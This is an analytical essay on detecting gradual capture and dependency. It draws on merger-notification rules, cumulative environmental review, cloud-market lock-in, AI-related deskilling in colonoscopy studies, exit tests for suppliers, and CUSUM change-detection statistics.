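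Australia adopted a rule that requires no evidence of purpose. Since January 2026, businesses have had to notify the ACCC of acquisitions above certain sizes and wait for approval. The ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions* describes an additional test for "creeping or serial acquisitions", which adds up three years of purchases that mainly involve the same or substitutable products. If the buyer and target together have Australian revenue of at least A$200 million, they must notify once the combined revenue of the purchased businesses reaches A$50 million. For a buyer with revenue of at least A$500 million, the threshold is A$10 million. In assessing a deal, the ACCC can in certain circumstances treat its effect as the combined effect of that deal and others from the previous three years.

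The advantage is that everyone can do the sum. Four businesses with revenue of A$2.5 million each, bought within three years, now count like one with A$10 million, whatever the buyer intended. But a patient buyer can stay below the limit. Suppose a very large company takes over one business with revenue of A$2.4 million every year. No three-year period contains more than four of these purchases, or A$9.6 million of revenue, so the company never has to notify under this test. After ten years it has bought A$24 million of revenue. The window moves forward with each purchase, much as the finance ministry's starting point moved with each cut to the inspectorate. Targets with revenue below A$2 million don't count at all, however many the company buys. The ACCC can still investigate deals that companies didn't have to notify, but it has to find out about them first.

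Lawmakers chose three years so the authority could assess strategic behaviour while accounting for market changes. That is a sensible compromise for shops and clinics, but probably too short for a political sequence that spans several elections.

An earlier Australian case shows what reviewing past acquisitions can reveal. When the supermarket group Woolworths sought a controlling interest in the pet-shop chain Petstock, the ACCC was less worried about that deal than about purchases Petstock had already made without telling the ACCC. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *ACCC and government call out private equity in merger reforms*, the ACCC cleared the deal on condition that Petstock sell 41 specialty pet stores.

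### What happens when nobody sees the small deals

The best evidence on overlooked small steps comes from the economist Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019). In 2001 Congress raised the size threshold for reporting mergers to $50 million. Wollmann compared newly exempt deals with deals of other sizes, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Nearly all of the rise came from firms responding to weaker scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that the change concentrated more than $50 billion of output over the next ten years.

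An increase in mergers does not necessarily harm competition. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) pointed out that Wollmann could not show that the extra deals reduced competition, and objected that the word "stealth" suggested bad intentions.

Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers the first objection for one industry, dialysis. Kidney patients need dialysis several times a week, so they go somewhere nearby, and two clinics can make up a whole market. Medicare, the US public health insurer, sets most prices, so clinics compete on quality. Wollmann followed about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Buyers had to report only around half of them. Exemption from reporting reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%, other things being equal. After exempt purchases that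 greatly increased local concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points, from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points, from 64%. Both rates had been stable before the purchases.

Wollmann also estimated that making every deal reportable would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the authorities $10 million. The benefit estimate relies on a model of how clinics and regulators would have behaved, and the cost estimate leaves out firms' compliance costs, but only a very large error would close the gap between them.

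These findings are clearer evidence for requiring small deals to be reported than for judging deals together. Many of the exempt purchases created a local duopoly or monopoly on their own, so an official reviewing just one of them would have seen the problem. Almost 90% of the reported deals that would have created highly concentrated markets led to forced sales of clinics, so per-step review worked well in dialysis when it took place. An assessor who finds a harmful build-up should therefore check whether anyone reviewed the steps. If nobody did, an ordinary review of each step may be enough to prevent the next build-up.

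### Splitting one project, and blaming it for another

In EU law, developers cannot avoid an environmental assessment by dividing a project into parts. The European Court of Justice applied this principle against Ireland in 1999. Ireland had exempted projects such as peat extraction and afforestation below certain sizes, even when several of them together would do significant damage. The court held that the law would fail in its purpose if all such projects could escape assessment because each was below the size limit. The principle covers both a single developer who splits up a plan and unconnected neighbours who are draining the same bog.

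The United States used to have a similarly broad approach. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of certain actions before approving them. For most of the period from 1978 to 2024, federal regulations required agencies to include cumulative effects, meaning the effects of an action added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, "regardless of what agency" or person took them (quoted in Paterson, 2026, *After Cumulative Effects*). The Trump administration withdrew all of these regulations in 2025.

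In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court also narrowed what the statute itself requires. Seven Utah counties and a railway company wanted an 88-mile line to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin towards refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved it, but a federal appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not analysed the effects of the additional drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision 8–0.

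*The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains the Court's reasons in detail. The text of the law is about the proposed project, and the oil wells and refineries were separate projects. The board had no authority over drilling or refining, so it was not legally a cause of their effects, even if it could foresee them. Judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choice of where to stop its analysis, and other agencies could study the other projects. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, reached the same result on the narrower ground that an agency need only gather information it could act on.

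Part of this reasoning is persuasive for any kind of sequence. Delaying one step because of what strangers may do later is unfair, and telling a railway regulator about refinery fumes is of little use if it has no power to reject the railway because of them. The assumption that another agency will cover the rest is much weaker. Kranz and Perls observe that the Court offered no evidence for it and that more projects may become exempt from review. Harms could then accumulate in the gaps between agencies, as Kasirzadeh describes for risk frameworks.

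Dividing a single project to make its effects look smaller is still unlawful in principle, but Kranz and Perls think the decision blurs the line between doing that and leaving a separate project out of the review. US courts have asked whether a part has "independent utility", which is close to the interdependence test in tax law and has the same weakness for gradual capture. A road section that is useful on its own passes the test, as does a Starlink terminal, so each would be judged separately.

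WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed 44 decisions from the first year after that ruling and found that agencies won over 80% of them. Agencies could still lose when they left out obviously adjacent projects or skipped the analysis of cumulative effects. In its review of 2025 cases, NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted four claims that an agency had wrongly split a project or ignored a connected one, and agencies won all four. Four claims are too few to show how often agencies split projects improperly, but they suggest that challengers will struggle to persuade a court to judge steps together when an agency has separated them.

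### Grouping steps for gradual capture

Each of these rules joins steps for a different reason, and each misses a different kind of sequence.

| What joins the steps | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to take the later steps | Binding-commitment test | Anyone who keeps the next step optional |
| One actor's plan | End-result test, Guideline 8 | Drift, rivalry and well-hidden plans |
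| Steps that are pointless alone | Interdependence test, independent utility | Steps that are each useful |
| Similar purchases by one buyer within a set period | Australia's three-year test | Slow buyers, tiny targets, several buyers acting separately |
| Effects on the same thing, whoever acts | EU law, the former US rule on cumulative effects | Little, but it can join far too much |

For gradual capture, it makes sense to start with the broadest of these reasons. The assessor names a function, such as front-line communications or the appointment of judges, and collects every step that changed who controls it or how hard it would be to replace whoever does. This also includes competitive and drifting sequences, which have no single planner. Plans and interdependence matter later, when the assessor asks why the steps happened and who should be held responsible for them.

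Collecting steps broadly risks the opposite error of picking out unrelated steps in hindsight and calling them a sequence. Suppose an education ministry made 40 decisions of equal weight about school budgets over eight years. Twenty-two moved control from the schools to the ministry, and eighteen moved it back. A critic who lists only the 22 can date and document every item and tell a true, alarming story, but the net movement toward the ministry is only four decisions. The ministry's defenders could produce an equally misleading list of the other eighteen.

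To prevent this, the assessor should write down the rule for including steps before looking at which way they went. "Every decision since 2018 that changed who controls school budgets" picks up all 40, while "Every power grab by the ministry" picks up 22 and assumes the conclusion. The rule should also include proposals that failed, as Guideline 8 does with abandoned acquisitions, because they may reveal a plan or show that other people could still say no. Applying the same rule to a comparable ministry that nobody suspects also helps. If that ministry looks just as bad, either the problem is wider than anyone thought or the rule would make any ministry's decisions look like a build-up.

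Both errors harm people. Mergers that escaped review hurt the dialysis patients. If the court had joined the three land sales in the Klauer case, the sellers would have lost deductions they were entitled to. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* warns that firms will abandon mergers that might have increased competition, because they can't predict how the agencies will treat them. A rule that adds up steps should therefore be published in advance and be clear enough that people can tell which of their earlier actions will count, which is the main advantage of Australia's arithmetic.

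### Choosing the baseline

Even after the steps are grouped for judgment, the verdict can depend on the baseline. The baseline could be conditions at a chosen start date, what would probably have happened without the steps, or a fixed standard that doesn't depend on history.

Suppose one supplier ran 20% of a government's critical computer systems in 2018, 50% in 2022 and 55% in 2026. Most of the growth came through a series of central contracts. Without those contracts, the government's departments would probably have hired the same supplier separately, and its share would now be 60%. The government treats a rise of more than 10 percentage points as a build-up and sets a ceiling of 50% for any one supplier.

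| Baseline | Value to compare with 55% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| State in 2018 | 20% | Up 35 points, so a build-up |
| State in 2022 | 50% | Up 5 points, so no build-up |
| Likely course without the contracts | 60% | The contracts reduced dependency |
| Fixed ceiling | 50% | Too high, whatever the cause |

All four verdicts are correct, but they answer different questions. An assessor needs a start date to measure how far things have moved, the likely course without the steps to decide whether the steps caused that movement, and a fixed standard to judge whether the present position is acceptable. People who disagree about a sequence are often answering different questions, and much of the argument disappears once they notice. The government in the example has equally good grounds to defend its contracts and to look for a second supplier.

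#### The start date

Either side can abuse the choice of start date. An accuser can start at an unusually low point, and a defender can start just after the largest change, as with the 2022 baseline. A defensible start is the last time someone with authority over the whole position examined and accepted it. For the government's computer systems, that might be a parliamentary debate on how much to rely on one supplier. Approval of a single contract would not qualify, because the reference point would again move with each contract.

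If there was no such moment, the assessor can start just before the first step that meets the written rule and try other dates. In the example, if the share rose steadily between 2018 and 2022, any start date in the first three years shows a build-up, so the verdict doesn't depend on one convenient year. If moving the start date by a few months reverses the verdict, readers need to know that too.

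#### The likely course without the steps

This comparison is standard in merger review, where the ACCC calls it the "future with and without" test. The authority usually starts from the conditions of competition before the merger and adjusts them for changes that are likely and imminent, such as a new competitor's plans to enter. It doesn't revert to pre-merger conditions just because the future is uncertain.

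This test can most clearly reverse a verdict when a firm is about to fail. If a struggling company would have closed anyway, its purchase by a rival may do little harm, even if it looks bad compared with last year's market. Before accepting that argument, the ACCC considers whether the company is likely to leave the market, whether another buyer would raise fewer concerns, and whether competition would be substantially weaker after the merger than after the closure. An assessor could ask similar questions of a government that says it had to take over a failing local authority.

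The baseline has to leave out the whole sequence. In the market of fifty firms, the buyer's share is 32% with its fifteenth purchase and 30% without it, a difference of only 2 points. Without any of the fifteen purchases, and with nothing else changed, its share would be 2%. A reviewer who carefully compares the market with and without each purchase can therefore reproduce all the failings of per-step review.

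Competition complicates the comparison. If one AI company had stopped buying computing power, a rival might have bought it instead, leaving concentration just as high. If a rule had stopped both companies, concentration would be lower. An assessor needs both comparisons, because an assessor who used only the first would excuse every company in a race.

The actor being assessed may also have shaped the baseline. A supplier that cuts its prices until a smaller competitor is close to bankruptcy can then argue that the competitor would have failed without a takeover. The price cuts should be counted as part of the sequence, and the baseline should assume they never happened. Comparison groups offer some protection because they rely on what happened elsewhere rather than on one party's account. Wollmann used mergers between firms that did not compete with each other to estimate how merger activity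 would have developed without the incentive to escape scrutiny. Close comparisons are much harder to find for a country's courts or an army's satellite links.

#### A fixed standard

A ceiling such as 30% of a market or 50% of critical systems can be applied without knowing the history or guessing what would otherwise have happened, and it can't drift with each approval. But a ceiling doesn't detect movement below it. The buyer in the fifty-firm market could stop after its fourteenth purchase, with exactly 30%, and never trigger the presumption, although its share had grown fifteenfold. A ceiling can also rule out a position that has been stable and well supervised for decades, as with many water companies.

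Standards can change during a sequence. The US reporting threshold was $50 million in 2001, and Wollmann now gives it as $134 million. That change was public and gradual, and inflation explains part of it. In a political sequence, however, the government being assessed may be able to rewrite the standard, for instance by changing the majority needed to amend the constitution. An assessor should then apply the standard in force at the start date and count the rewriting as one of the steps.

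## Measuring centralisation, dependency and the ability to leave

The government whose main supplier ran 55% of its critical computer systems had set a limit on a supplier's share of those systems, which is usually the easiest measure to get. Suppose its officials had also recorded four other measures over the same years.

| Measure | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's share of critical systems | 20% | 50% | 55% |
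| Other suppliers that could take over | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Exit time | 2 months | 5 months | 14 months |
| Staff who can run the systems without the supplier | 40 | 25 | 6 |
| Last time officials overruled the supplier on something it cared about | 2018 | 2021 | 2021 |

Judged by share, the build-up nearly stopped in 2022, but the government then lost its ability to leave faster than before. Exit time rose by three months in the first four years and by nine in the next four, and the government also lost more of its capable staff in the second period.

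A high share can also wrongly suggest capture. A school that buys all its paper from one shop gives that shop a 100% share, but the school could change shops tomorrow and lose nothing, and it would do so if the shop doubled its prices. Heavy use is not capture when users can leave easily, because they can still contest the supplier's position.

### Shares and alternatives

Market share depends on what the assessor counts. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI models. Closed models, whose developers don't let others download them, handled about 80% of the tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models, so they accounted for about 97% of spending. An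 assessor should choose one unit at the start and keep it, because switching from tokens to spending would make closed models' share appear to rise by 17 percentage points even if the market hadn't changed.

The number of workable alternatives is a better guide to dependency, if the assessor counts only suppliers that could take over the function at the scale required. Knowing whom those suppliers depend on also helps. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) represents the AI industry as a network of organisations, with arrows running from those that provide chips, computing power, data or models to those that use them. Suppose a hospital can choose among three AI companies that all rent computers from the same cloud provider. The hospital has two alternatives if its AI company fails, but none if the cloud provider fails. Redrawing the map at intervals would show whether once-independent suppliers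 have come to depend on the same source.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) describes a real case of this in the summary of its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025). Many firms sell platforms for building and running software in the cloud, but these platforms need infrastructure, meaning raw processing, storage and networking. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30–40% of the infrastructure market in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google, the third-largest provider, had 5–10%. The CMA concluded that independent platform sellers put only limited competitive pressure on the infrastructure providers. A customer that counted all these sellers as alternatives would be much less safe than it believed.

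### Exit time and exit cost

An assessor should count exit time from the moment a customer decides to leave or learns that it must. Some of the tasks can overlap. For example, if a customer needs three months to choose a replacement, and can then move its data in two months while retraining its staff over four, exit takes seven months.

Whether an exit time is too long depends on how much warning the customer gets and how long it can do without the function. Suppose exit takes 90 days, the contract guarantees 30 days' notice, and the customer can do without the function for 10 days. The service stops on day 30 and is not restored until day 90, a gap of 60 days, which is 50 more than the customer can manage. The same exit time would be harmless if the customer could do without the function for three months.

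*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) offers a simpler grading for firms that can't estimate days. The firm lists every AI component behind each important service, including those inside products it has bought. It marks each dependency as *substitutable* if it could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort, *degradable* if the service could fall back on something more limited, such as a manual process, and *irreducible* if the service can't run without the component. The grades need checking at every step. A dependency marked degradable because clerks could do the work by hand becomes irreducible when the last of them retires, even if nobody has signed a new contract.

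Exit cost sets a rough limit on what a supplier can demand. If leaving would cost a customer £6 million and it plans five years ahead, the supplier can overcharge it by up to £1.2 million a year before leaving would save money. Such figures are uncertain because most customers have never tried to leave. In *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees*, the CMA said it might give more weight to the views of customers who had switched or considered switching, because they were likely to know more about the obstacles than those who hadn't. That is sensible, although customers who considered a move may also be unusually unhappy with their supplier.

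### Why so few cloud customers switch

UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of them switch provider each year. At that rate, fewer than one in ten would have moved after a decade.

Customers may stay because they are satisfied, so a low switching rate doesn't prove that anyone is stuck. In *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026), Amazon wrote that it had welcomed the chance to show that it was delivering competition and value, and was disappointed that the investigation recommended tougher regulation of AWS. Changing models on the OpenRouter marketplace is relatively easy, and the open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance at a fraction of the price, yet most of the traffic stayed with the closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* presents this as a sign of switching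 costs, but it could just as well mean that customers thought the last 10% of performance was worth the money.

Besides the switching rate, the CMA found that providers charged *egress fees* for moving data out of their clouds. Their services differed in features and interfaces, so customers struggled to compare or replace them. Staff trained on one cloud also lacked the skills for another. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, which would be hard to sustain if customers could easily take a better offer. Together, these findings are good evidence that many customers were locked in, but we can't tell from them how many would have left if switching had been easier.

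The importance of the egress fees is disputed. The CMA called them a key commercial barrier, particularly for smaller customers and those storing a lot of data. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, reply that small businesses have always been able to move their data freely and that large ones can usually negotiate. They cite a report for the European Commission that put the one-time cost of transferring data at less than 1% of annual cloud spending. Reconfiguring the data, running two clouds during the move and paying for duplicate software licences cost far more.

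If a rival's offer would save a customer 5% of its annual bill, a transfer fee of 1% of that bill pays for itself in about ten weeks. If the whole move costs half a year's bill, the customer needs ten years to recover the cost. Customers with unusually large stores of data could face higher fees even when the average is below 1%, so the two sides may partly be describing different firms, but their claims about small customers conflict.

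Events in 2026 should help settle the question. In March the CMA decided, in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), to rely on voluntary steps by AWS and Microsoft instead of opening the formal cloud investigations that its inquiry had recommended. Both companies would waive egress fees for at least 180 days once a UK customer decided to switch even one service. These terms address two of Hogg and Bulla's complaints about the waivers providers introduced in 2024, which required customers to leave completely and within a short time. The companies would also lower fees for customers who use several clouds simultaneously. The CMA wrote that the effect on customer choice "remains to be seen".

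At the first progress check, in October, both companies had dropped the switching fees, connected their data centres to Google's and begun offering AI tools to help with switching, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds, and planned another update for spring 2027. The EU's Data Act will end switching fees from 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*.

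Exit fees have now fallen to zero, so an assessor who tracked only those fees would record complete success. The switching rate over the next few years will be more informative. If it stays below 1%, either the fees were never the main obstacle or most customers are happy where they are. Interviews with customers who began a move and gave up could help show which.

Software licences may prove harder to deal with than fees. The CMA's 2025 investigation found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers for the same products. A customer that leaves Microsoft's cloud but keeps using Microsoft's database may therefore pay more for the database. TechRadar's opinion piece *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in* connects this with gradual capture, arguing that each public purchase from Microsoft looks like sensible,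 low-risk value for money, but that together these purchases have built one supplier so deeply into public-sector data, identity and security systems that competing for the next contract becomes difficult. The article offers no measurements. To check whether the claim is true of its own systems, a department would need roughly the five measures in the table above.

### Skills kept in-house

A fallback that relies on people works only if those people can still do the job. *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that excessive reliance on AI erodes human skill and leaves individuals, societies and countries vulnerable when AI systems fail or become unavailable. It also argues that AI safety research should treat this as a problem in its own right. Its case rests on detailed scenarios,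 which can show how people might lose skills but not how common or how large the loss is. The most direct evidence on those questions comes from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to spot growths. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

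This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou considers an important omission. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that detection was low throughout, so the result may not carry over to American doctors, who have a detection target of 35%.

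An assessor should be cautious about these results for two reasons. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Colonoscopies done *with* AI also found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same centres had before they introduced AI. Severe deskilling could explain the lower rate, but so could a change in patients or workload that reduced detection both with and without AI.

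*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial in Norway, which recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
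|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies' results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, both results matter for dependency, because when a supplier fails without warning, the Polish figures may be the better guide to the first weeks and the Norwegian figures to the months that follow. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the existing evidence doesn't establish how large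 or lasting such losses of skill are, and recommends measuring doctors' performance directly both with and without AI.

Headcount and certificates are poor measures of skill, because a team can keep its size and qualifications for years after it last did the work unaided. A better test is to have staff handle a sample of real cases without the system and compare their results with those from an earlier sample of similar difficulty. How often to do this depends on the task. *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) presents a theoretical model of people who sometimes have AI and sometimes have to manage without it. For some tasks they do best by using AI whenever they can, and for others by never using it, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often AI is available. A rare emergency procedure that staff forget quickly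 therefore needs testing much more often than routine correspondence.

### Who can overrule whom

Contracts and constitutions set out who may overrule whom, but an assessor also needs to know who could do it in practice, and how quickly. A ministry and its supplier may both have the right to end their contract. But if the ministry must give six months' notice and the supplier can switch off the service in an afternoon, only the supplier can act in time in a crisis.

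The record of past disagreements is the best evidence of practical power, but it is easy to misread. If officials haven't overruled a supplier for five years, the supplier may have behaved well, or officials may no longer dare to overrule it. Officials may also see only the options the supplier has chosen for them, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Counting refusals won't distinguish these cases, so the assessor should look for occasions when the two sides clearly wanted different things and note who gave way.

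In the UK cloud case, the CMA kept the option of a formal investigation while it negotiated, and AWS and Microsoft gave up their switching fees. That suggests the threat had some effect, but the fees may have been easy to give up, since they made up less than 1% of most customers' spending and EU law was about to end them in Europe anyway. By March 2026, the CMA had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing practices, which probably matter more to the company. It opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software in May and in October proposed to give the company *strategic market status*, which would let the CMA impose rules on its conduct. The CMA has until February 2027 to decide. Any change to the licences after that will be better evidence of who can overrule whom than the end of the fees was.

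### Are AI suppliers becoming harder to leave?

Narayanan and Kapur (2026) argue in *Up the Stack* that leaving an AI supplier is currently easy. AI companies earn much of their revenue by running models for customers, and the leading models are similar enough for customers to swap one for another. Competition should therefore push prices down towards the cost of running the models. The essay compares AI with six earlier industries that needed enormous investment, including railways, electricity and telecoms. Most of the companies that built the infrastructure earned thin profits or went bankrupt. Makers of business software, by contrast, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave.

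Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to copy software makers by selling products that become part of a customer's daily operations, rather than just access to a model, and by deliberately building in switching costs. The software industry's history is a good reason to expect them to try, but their success is less certain because rivals have an equally strong interest in making it easy to leave.

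Max von Thun, director of the Open Markets Institute Europe, expects lock-in to come from personal agents, AI systems that shop, send email and make bookings for their users. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) argues that an agent that knows someone's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and social media accounts is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Large companies can also tie agents to products people already use, as Google does with Search and Android and Meta does with WhatsApp and Instagram. But he accepts that the market for agents is still competitive, so this too is a forecast.

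*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* holds instead that the American AI companies' users already face significant, though not insurmountable, switching costs. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) treats dependence on model providers as less of a problem, because a firm that uses AI to write its own software owns the code and can take it elsewhere. The firm then depends on AI infrastructure rather than a software vendor, and the infrastructure is generally easier to change. The paper also warns that vendors of ready-made software are adding AI features that make their products harder to leave. The CMA expects AI coding agents to make switching cloud providers at least somewhat easier.

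Much of this disagreement is about which product the customer would be leaving. A firm may need an afternoon to change the model behind a program it wrote itself, and a year to replace an AI product that holds its records and runs its approvals. An assessor should measure the two exit times separately at every contract renewal. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, changing the model will stay quick while replacing the product takes longer, possibly with no change in any supplier's share. If the time needed to replace the product has not grown after several renewals, that would count against their forecast.

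### Running the function without the supplier

Most estimates of exit time are guesses until someone tests them. In an *exit test*, an organisation runs a function without its supplier for a set period and measures what happens.

Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 letters a week and an AI system sorts them all. In a two-week test, the staff sort the letters by hand and manage 6,000 a week, so the backlog grows by 4,000 a week. If the office can tolerate a backlog of 20,000 letters, it can manage without the AI system for five weeks. Bringing in another system would take fourteen weeks under its current plan, so the backlog would reach its limit nine weeks before the replacement was ready. The office could train more sorters or shorten the plan, and repeating the test would show whether the change had worked.

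Exit tests also uncover dependencies that nobody had listed. The staff may discover that the address database won't open without the supplier's login, or that a second product they were relying on uses the same AI, so the test should cut off everything the supplier provides for the function. The office should also decide beforehand what counts as acceptable work. Otherwise a manager could call any delay a failure to justify keeping the system, or call any backlog a success to report good news.

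A pass is weaker evidence than it seems. The staff know the test will end, so they may work harder than they could keep up for months. The supplier still answers questions and holds the data, which it might not do after a quarrel. Two weeks is also too short for some problems to appear, such as missing security updates. When one office tests, every other customer stays with the current supplier, so a rival has capacity to spare. If a hundred offices had to leave in the same month, most might find the rival full.

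A test also does not measure willingness to leave. A government may be able to run its systems alone and still not dare to leave, because the supplier also employs thousands of voters or controls something else the government needs.

Tests that switch the system off can also do harm. If AI helps inexperienced doctors find polyps, as it did in Norway, then switching it off means they will miss some polyps they would otherwise have found. Where mistakes are dangerous, staff can practise without the system on recorded cases, or a second team can use the system to check their work.

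The length of the test should depend on what it is meant to measure. Switching a system off on random days, as the Polish centres did, shows how people perform when they lose it suddenly, while removing it for months shows whether they recover. An organisation that runs only the longer test may learn that its staff would eventually recover, but not whether it could keep operating through the first week.

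## Telling a sustained direction from noise

Suppose the tax office repeats its exit test a year later and the staff sort 5,700 letters a week by hand instead of 6,000. They may be losing the skill, or a few of them may have been ill. Almost any measure of control or dependency varies a little from one reading to the next. An assessor who reacts to every bad reading will often see a build-up where there is none, but may miss a real one until it is complete by waiting for an unmistakable reading. Engineers who monitor factory production have a well-tested method for this problem, and political scientists have a cruder rule for countries.

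### Adding up small deviations

The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading is very far from normal. A common limit is three standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely readings usually scatter. This alarm works for sudden jumps but is poor at detecting a small, lasting shift, because it tests each reading separately, much as per-step review does with decisions.

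In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that remembers, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. To watch for a rise, the assessor does the following with each new reading:

1. Work out how many standard deviations the reading is above the normal average. Call this y.
2. Subtract an allowance, k, which is half the size of the shift worth detecting. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5.
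3. Add the result to the running total, C. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, h, which is 5 in the example below.

The formula is Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k), starting from C₀ = 0, where yₙ is the latest deviation and k is the allowance. Bourazas (2026) explains the allowance and the reset to zero in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture. The allowance keeps pulling the sum down, because a sum of purely random deviations would otherwise wander further and further from zero. The reset discards old evidence that all was well. Without it, ten good years would build up a negative total that a later decline had to offset before anyone noticed it.

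Suppose an agency normally awards 20% of its contracts each month without competition, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An alarm that checks each month separately would go off at 32%.

| Month | Awarded without competition | y | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 19% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
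| 6 | 24% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 28% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 21% | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 25% | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 27% | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 11 | 26% | 1.50 | 5.75 |

No month comes close to 32%, but the running total passes 5 in month 11. The total was last at zero in month 4, so the change probably began in month 5, and the average since then is 25.3%. An almost normal reading in month 8 lowered the total slightly but did not reset it to zero.

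The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates the average number of readings each alarm needs when it is set to detect both rises and falls.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading alarm | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing the three-standard-deviation limit, which is why that alarm takes 44 readings on average. The CUSUM takes about 10 and also gives slightly fewer false alarms. The single-reading alarm is a little faster for very large shifts, so engineers often run both.

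### False alarms and delay

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats this trade-off as the fundamental problem of the field. An approximation from the lecture by Bourazas shows how false alarms and detection delay change together for a CUSUM that detects only increases, with k = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
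|---|---|---|
| 2.85 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 3.50 | 200 | 7.4 |
| 4.39 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 5.07 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth delays detection by only four or five more readings. The delay is worth accepting if readings arrive weekly and an alarm leads to an accusation, but not if they arrive yearly and an alarm only leads someone to look more closely.

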